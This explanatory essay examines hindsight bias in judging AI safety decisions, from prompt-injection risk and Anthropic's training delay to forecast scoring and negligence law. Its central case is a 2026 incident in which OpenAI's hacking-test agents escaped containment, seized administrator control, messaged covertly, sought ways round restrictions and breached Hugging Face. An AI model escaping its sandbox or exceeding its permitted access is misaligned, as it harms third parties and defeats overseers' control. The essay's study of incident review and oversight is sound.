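A good record can also make people less careful. In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that this was happening with AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending email on a user's behalf. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes the main passages of his argument. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Companies nevertheless let agents take consequential actions based on unreliable output. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the companies become less careful or stop having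 people check the actions, reasoning that "it worked last time".

Rehberger borrows the term "normalization of deviance" from Diane Vaughan. It describes how organisations that ignore safety rules without suffering harm come to treat this as normal. Some people partly blame this process for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rehberger writes that companies confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". In the near-miss experiments, individuals similarly felt safer after escaping harm by luck.

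If Rehberger is right, even the ten-release calculation is too optimistic, because the company's behaviour changes along the way. If a person checked the first thousand agent actions and the company then removed the checks, those actions are poor evidence about the next thousand. Attackers may also wait until agents handle something worth stealing. Willison, who shares the concern, asks whether anyone will care before prompt injection causes economic harm that makes headlines.

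Still, relaxing a safeguard is sometimes right. A company has good reason to review fewer actions if its reviewers have examined many thousands, caught every attack that testers planted and found almost nothing else to stop. Merely not having had a disaster doesn't justify cutting back on review.

### A delay with no incident behind it

Precautions are just as hard to judge by results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and described steps the company was taking itself. One was to delay pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The delay was mainly meant to give Anthropic time to improve the security of the model's weights,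 the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions.

Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. However, Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that calls for the industry to slow down had grown louder in the preceding months, after AI models appeared to evade human instructions.

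If Anthropic then goes a year without a serious incident, supporters of the delay could say that it worked and critics could say that it was unnecessary. Both would be "resulting". Suppose the chance of a serious incident was 4% without the delay, and the delay either halved it or did nothing. The chance of an uneventful year would be 98% if the delay halved the risk and 96% if it did nothing, so such a year would favour the supporters by only 1.02 to 1. An incident would be stronger evidence, favouring the critics by 2 to 1, but still far from conclusive.

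Even a delay that reduced the risk could have set Anthropic too far back. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. To decide whether the delay was wise, a reviewer would have to compare the lost time with the reduction in risk that Anthropic could reasonably expect when it made the decision.

Forecasters have already tried to estimate one of the benefits. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic has also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research, which could matter more. If the company did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the same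 forecasting model predicts that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later.

These estimates treat the delay as a way to slow AI down, but Amodei's main stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. Whether it did so depends on how Anthropic used the six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic has begun to admit could investigate this and check whether security and alignment had improved by January, which would be better evidence than a year without incidents.

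### One quiet year against many forecasts

Results are the right test of a forecast's accuracy, provided there are enough of them. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability that a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that one person gives a 10% chance of an AI disaster next year and another gives 1%:

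| Result | Score of the 10% forecast | Score of the 1% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| Disaster | 0.8100 | 0.9801 |

After an uneventful year, the 1% forecast scores better by less than 0.01, on a scale where a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. It would also score better in nine years out of ten if the true risk were 10%. The uneventful year is evidence for 1% over 10% by a ratio of 1.1 to 1, the same as for one uneventful release. A single disaster within ten years would reverse the ranking, with a total score of 0.90 for always forecasting 10% and 0.98 for always forecasting 1%.

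Many separate questions would distinguish the forecasters much faster. If they gave these same probabilities for each of 100 unrelated hazards, one forecaster would expect about ten disasters and the other about one. But even a large set of questions may not separate forecasters of similar skill. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which was far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). In three earlier seasons, the professionals had a larger lead and the results did separate the two groups.

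Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had more to work with than a single quiet year. The writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Todd's own forecasts were included. Most people had expected progress to be too slow, and superforecasters and the public were furthest off. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the largest misses concerned mathematics and programming:

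| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
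| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of surveyed AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

It is fair to judge these forecasts by their results because they concerned measurable things, many of the misses were large, and most were in the same direction. However, the misses are not fully independent, because one fast trend in AI capabilities lies behind several of them. A bad miss also doesn't prove bad reasoning. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. That was arguably sensible at the time, even though the faster trend continued. Todd also admits to an error that would have been a mistake whatever the outcome. He misread the growth curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

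The results also depend on which forecasts are graded. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd, because only one of the five predictions it had settled by August came true. The four misses were too optimistic about AI, including one that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be extreme, and it counts a prediction that comes true late as a miss. Todd found that company leaders' six-month predictions held up well if they were given six to 18 months to come true. Todd's comparison is therefore the better guide to what forecasters in general expected. The Ledger is still useful as a warning against taking famous people's dates literally. Neither directly tests anyone's estimate of the chance of disaster.

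### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on what people do, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". Suppose someone warns of a 10% risk and the company fixes the flaw. If a year then passes without an incident, a simple Brier score counts that against the warning, even though the warning may have prevented one.

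Anyone whose prediction failed can use this defence, so it needs checking case by case. For GPT-2 it is fairly weak. While OpenAI withheld the largest version, its caution could have been one reason the company found no malicious use. But OpenAI then released the full model, and thezvi says the impact turned out to be "nothing". The delay may have given others time to prepare, but withholding the model probably prevented little harm.

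Forecasters can make such warnings easier to judge by giving two probabilities in advance, for example a 10% chance of harm if the company releases the model as planned and 2% if it fixes the flaw first. But only the forecast for what the company actually does can be scored, so if it fixes the flaw, the 10% forecast is never tested. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts like these first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, which already match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Comparing companies that heeded a warning with companies that ignored it would help a little, but the more careful companies probably differ in other ways too.

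The reason behind a warning is often easier to test. If someone warns that attackers could take over an agent through its email, a security team can try this on a test copy before the release. A successful attack would justify the warning even if the company then fixed the flaw and no customer was harmed.

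## Incident reviews and negligence claims after AI failures in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure everything the models could do. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16, and OpenAI found out four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

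The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that its staff had seen signs of trouble well before the breach:

| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and disallowed internet access | OpenAI does not say |
| June 27 | Agents in a hacking test scanning the internal network and using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
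| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began repairs |
| July 7 | Repairs in place | Resumed the hacking tests |

The escape began on July 8, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11.

### "Could have" and "should have"

In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that with the benefit of hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have" instead of "could have" in the same sentence, and adds that the incident "should never have occurred". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals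 could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI did, since an earlier response might still have failed.

Saying that a signal "should" have triggered a response means that someone had reason to act at the time. Saying that it "could" have done so implies no criticism, because that is true of almost any signal. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, focused on the weaker wording in the technical report. But the blog post's wording is odd too, because it combines "should" with hindsight, and staff had no reason to act on signals that looked important only in hindsight. Each decision has to be judged separately.

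### What staff knew at each point

In late May, a team saw agents reach the internet where OpenAI had disallowed it. If the team told nobody in charge, it deserves criticism whatever happened later, because a control had failed by OpenAI's own rules and reporting this would have taken almost no effort. The problem was also known. That month METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a report on 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, some of them by escaping from test environments. OpenAI had contributed to the report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. However, only someone who knows the outcome would say that the team should have expected hundreds of agents to attack another company, since the agents OpenAI describes from May were mostly trying to find files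 missing from their tasks.

The June 27 decision is harder to defend. On-call staff knew that agents in a hacking test, running with reduced safeguards, were exploring OpenAI's internal network and using an unauthorised message board. A test can usually be stopped and run again, so a pause would have done little harm while staff found out how far the agents had got. In their defence, strange network activity is less alarming during a hacking test, and they may have seen many similar false alarms. The agents had taken administrator control on June 26, but responders seem to have discovered this only on July 5, so it would be unfair to say that staff knowingly left a compromised system running. OpenAI has not published enough to show whether they should have looked harder on June 27.

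The response on July 5 and 6 was mostly sound. Staff took the service offline the same day, blocked the route the agents had used and told the software's developer about the flaw. The agents later got out through a separate, previously unknown flaw, so blaming the responders for missing it would be hindsight. The fault was in communication. On-call staff had known for more than a week that agents had been messaging one another, and another team had known for over a month. Passing this on required no prediction, yet the leaders of the response did not grasp it.

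On July 7 OpenAI restarted the tests, two days after discovering that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure. The company already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which one AI system reads another's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. A reviewer could object to restarting them without this monitoring even without knowing about the Hugging Face incident.

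OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The exact combination may have been hard to foresee, but the impossible tasks and the persistence were not. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, the test's creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

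OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim concerns the system in use by late August, after OpenAI had improved its monitors "using the hindsight of our investigation". The monitoring available on July 7 might have caught less. Leaving it off was still a poor choice, because even an imperfect monitor would have given staff a chance to notice.

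### Gaps in the public record

OpenAI has published what its staff decided but very little about why. According to the LessWrong critique, the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. To reconstruct the situation as Dekker recommends, a reviewer would need to know what else the on-call staff were dealing with on June 27, whom they consulted and what similar alerts had turned out to mean. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also left out the specific prompt it gave the agents.

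There may have been other warnings. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes agents posting on a public wiki in June about getting round their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the episode, but its August technical report doesn't mention it. The episode makes the staff's June 27 decision look worse only if they knew about the wiki by then.

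The independent investigation does not fill these gaps. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, which excludes the events of late May, and almost all the data came from July 7 or later. The seven agreed questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test contributed. The investigators agreed not to assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. They took no payment and read about 1,300 transcripts with much help from AI. Their work is valuable evidence about the agents, but it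 cannot establish whether OpenAI's staff made good decisions.

Before OpenAI published the dates of the decisions, an outside expert told Scientific American that letting the agent get so far was "probably slightly reckless in some ways". Much of the evidence then was the outcome itself. Baron and Hershey would allow an outsider to draw a tentative conclusion from the outcome, and the expert's "probably" and "slightly" made the conclusion suitably tentative.

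### The escape of September 20

On September 20, an agent in an information-search test found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, although OpenAI had not given it internet access. The incident was far less harmful than the July attack, but OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in response. The company said the incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking the system in further tests of its own. The pause lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

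The warning resembled the one in late May, when agents also reached the internet without permission. This time the company treated a near miss as a failure. In Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, by contrast, people rated a lucky manager much like a successful one.

By September OpenAI had learned what unauthorised internet access could lead to, so the pause doesn't prove that the team in May was careless. It also doesn't prove that OpenAI now judges warnings independently of outcomes, because the company had just been through a notorious disaster and public pressure was high. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. The escape may not have been the only one that weekend. Kahn mentions evidence from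 the research firm Transluce that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

### What near-miss reports would add

Reviewers who start from a disaster see the warnings that came before it, but not the similar warnings that no disaster followed. Suppose that OpenAI's staff had let tests continue after 200 alerts like the one on June 27, and one of those tests led to a breach. The risk of continuing would then have been about 0.5%. If there had been only four such alerts, the same breach would suggest a risk closer to 25%, though four cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Reviewers can't work out which estimate is closer to the truth from the attack on Hugging Face alone, but they could from a log of near misses.

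METR has proposed that AI companies keep such logs and that independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious incidents. To do this well, the researchers would have to interview staff, run the models involved and search the training data. The Decoder lists the questions METR wants answered, including whether an agent would have behaved even worse in other circumstances. This question lets investigators choose cases by how dangerous the behaviour was, because choosing by damage alone would miss cases where luck prevented harm.

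In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of unsafe events from pilots and others since 1976, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. AI companies would probably need similar protection to record near misses frankly, because those records could help someone sue them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that only reaches the internet without permission would probably not qualify.

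OpenAI now calls in staff at any hour for the most severe alerts and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27 the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it, whereas staff now need a reason to continue after such an alert. The rule will interrupt some harmless work, but it makes later reviews fairer because reviewers can check whether staff followed it without considering the outcome.

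OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.) Reviewers could use these documents to judge a decision without knowing how it turned out.

### Judging a flood after it happens

Courts deciding negligence claims face the same difficulty as incident reviewers. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against risks that a reasonable person would have foreseen. The American judge Learned Hand put this into a formula in 1947: failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

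Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping the test on June 27 would have cost OpenAI $200,000 and that a breach would cause $20 million of damage. OpenAI would then have been required to stop the test if the chance of a breach was above 1%. Hindsight distorts the jury's estimate of that chance, because jurors must judge it as it looked on June 27 but already know that the breach occurred.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how knowing the outcome affects judgments of negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. One group read evidence from an administrative hearing held before any flood and decided whether a city should pay for someone to operate a drawbridge in winter to reduce the flood risk. Another group read parallel evidence from a trial held after a flood and decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking this precaution. In the first group, 24% thought the precaution was necessary,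 while 57% of the second group found the city negligent. The second group also rated the flood as more likely.

A third group, which also judged after the flood, was warned about hindsight and urged to think of other ways events could have turned out. This instruction was meant to reduce the bias but made no significant difference. Telling people to think of other outcomes may reduce the bias less than making them explain how each could have happened.

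The two main groups answered slightly different questions. The hearing concerned spending public money, while the trial concerned an owner whose property had already flooded, so sympathy for the owner could account for some of the gap. But jurors feel this sympathy in real trials too, so the result is still a reason to worry about verdicts, even if the experiment does not isolate hindsight bias. Expert witnesses are not a complete remedy, since the anesthesiologists in Caplan's study judged identical care more harshly when the injury was permanent.

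American evidence law offers some protection. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. If Hugging Face sued, it generally could not use OpenAI's new monitoring and stricter network controls to prove that the company had been negligent in July. Companies can therefore fix hazards with less fear that the fix will be used against them. The rule generally does not exclude a company's own statements about what went wrong, so "should have" could matter in court. Legal scrutiny began in August, when Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena.

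### Standards written before the accident

A court can reduce the influence of hindsight by comparing a decision with a standard that existed beforehand. One such standard is custom, meaning what other companies in the industry did. A jury doesn't need to estimate how likely the breach was to establish whether other developers monitored their hacking tests in June 2026.

However, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats caught in a storm without working radios, Hand held that common practice does not settle what care requires, because a whole trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. This is a serious concern in AI, where a few companies set the custom and the technology changes within months. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real-world systems during testing. If weak containment was common, OpenAI could say that it followed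 normal practice. But a plaintiff could reply that such a widespread danger was foreseeable, and this reply seems stronger than the defense against any company that knew of such incidents at the time.

A company's own written safety framework can be a stricter standard, since the company chose it before anything went wrong. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points to OpenAI's promise that if a model reaches the "critical" level of dangerous capability, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. One sign of that level is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Platformer asked OpenAI whether the model behind the attack qualified, and OpenAI did not respond.

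If staff had already seen evidence that the model met this definition, carrying on would have broken the promise whether or not anyone was harmed. If the attack was the first good evidence, the promise applies only to what OpenAI did afterwards. Whether a decision breached a framework also depends on which models the framework covers. The main model in the July attack was internal, and OpenAI's frontier governance framework of May 2026 covers released models but includes internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from models getting round oversight.

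Holding companies to their own frameworks favors those that promise little, because they have less to breach. Courts could avoid rewarding vagueness by treating a framework as evidence of which risks the company foresaw, while still asking whether the promised precautions were enough. California's law also sets a minimum by requiring large developers to publish a framework, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for failing to follow it, even if no one is harmed.

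### Making companies pay for bad luck

Under strict liability, which American courts apply to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. A court applying this rule would not need to decide whether the on-call staff acted reasonably on June 27. It would still have to decide whether OpenAI's agents caused the loss and how large the loss was, but hindsight distorts those questions much less.

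In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) argues for treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability. Weil also argues that strict liability cannot make a company account for the full cost of the worst catastrophes, because no company could pay for them. Weil therefore proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller harm shows that the company was risking a much larger one that it could not have paid for.

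An invented example shows how large these damages might be. Suppose a practice carries a 1% yearly chance of a $50 million accident and a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the company is worth $100 billion:

- Expected harm from the catastrophe: 0.0001 × $1 trillion = $100 million a year
- What the company would expect to pay for it: 0.0001 × $100 billion = $10 million a year
- Extra damages per small accident to cover the difference: $90 million / 0.01 = $9 billion

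A $50 million accident would therefore result in a bill of just over $9 billion. The proposal's main attraction is that it penalises risk as well as harm. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe just after an alarming accident, when hindsight is likely to inflate the estimate. If the jury said 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the extra damages would rise to $90 billion. The escape of September 20 might not lead to a lawsuit if nobody suffered a loss. A regulator's penalty for breaking a safety rule is more useful in such cases.

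There are still good reasons to let outcomes count in liability. Courts cannot examine every risky decision, and a harmful result is a practical reason to examine one. AI developers also know far more about their systems than outsiders do and have a motive to present their decisions favourably. Baron and Hershey considered a result fair evidence in that kind of situation. A company that must pay whenever its risks harm others also has a reason to estimate those risks honestly beforehand, at least when it can afford the damages.

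Compensation is a separate matter from blame. Hugging Face had to deal with the breach whether OpenAI's staff were careless or unlucky. OpenAI chose to run the tests and stood to benefit from them, so it is fair for OpenAI to bear the cost, and a court can order that based on the outcome alone. But to find the June 27 decision negligent, the court needs evidence of what staff knew that day, and most of that evidence is still inside the company.
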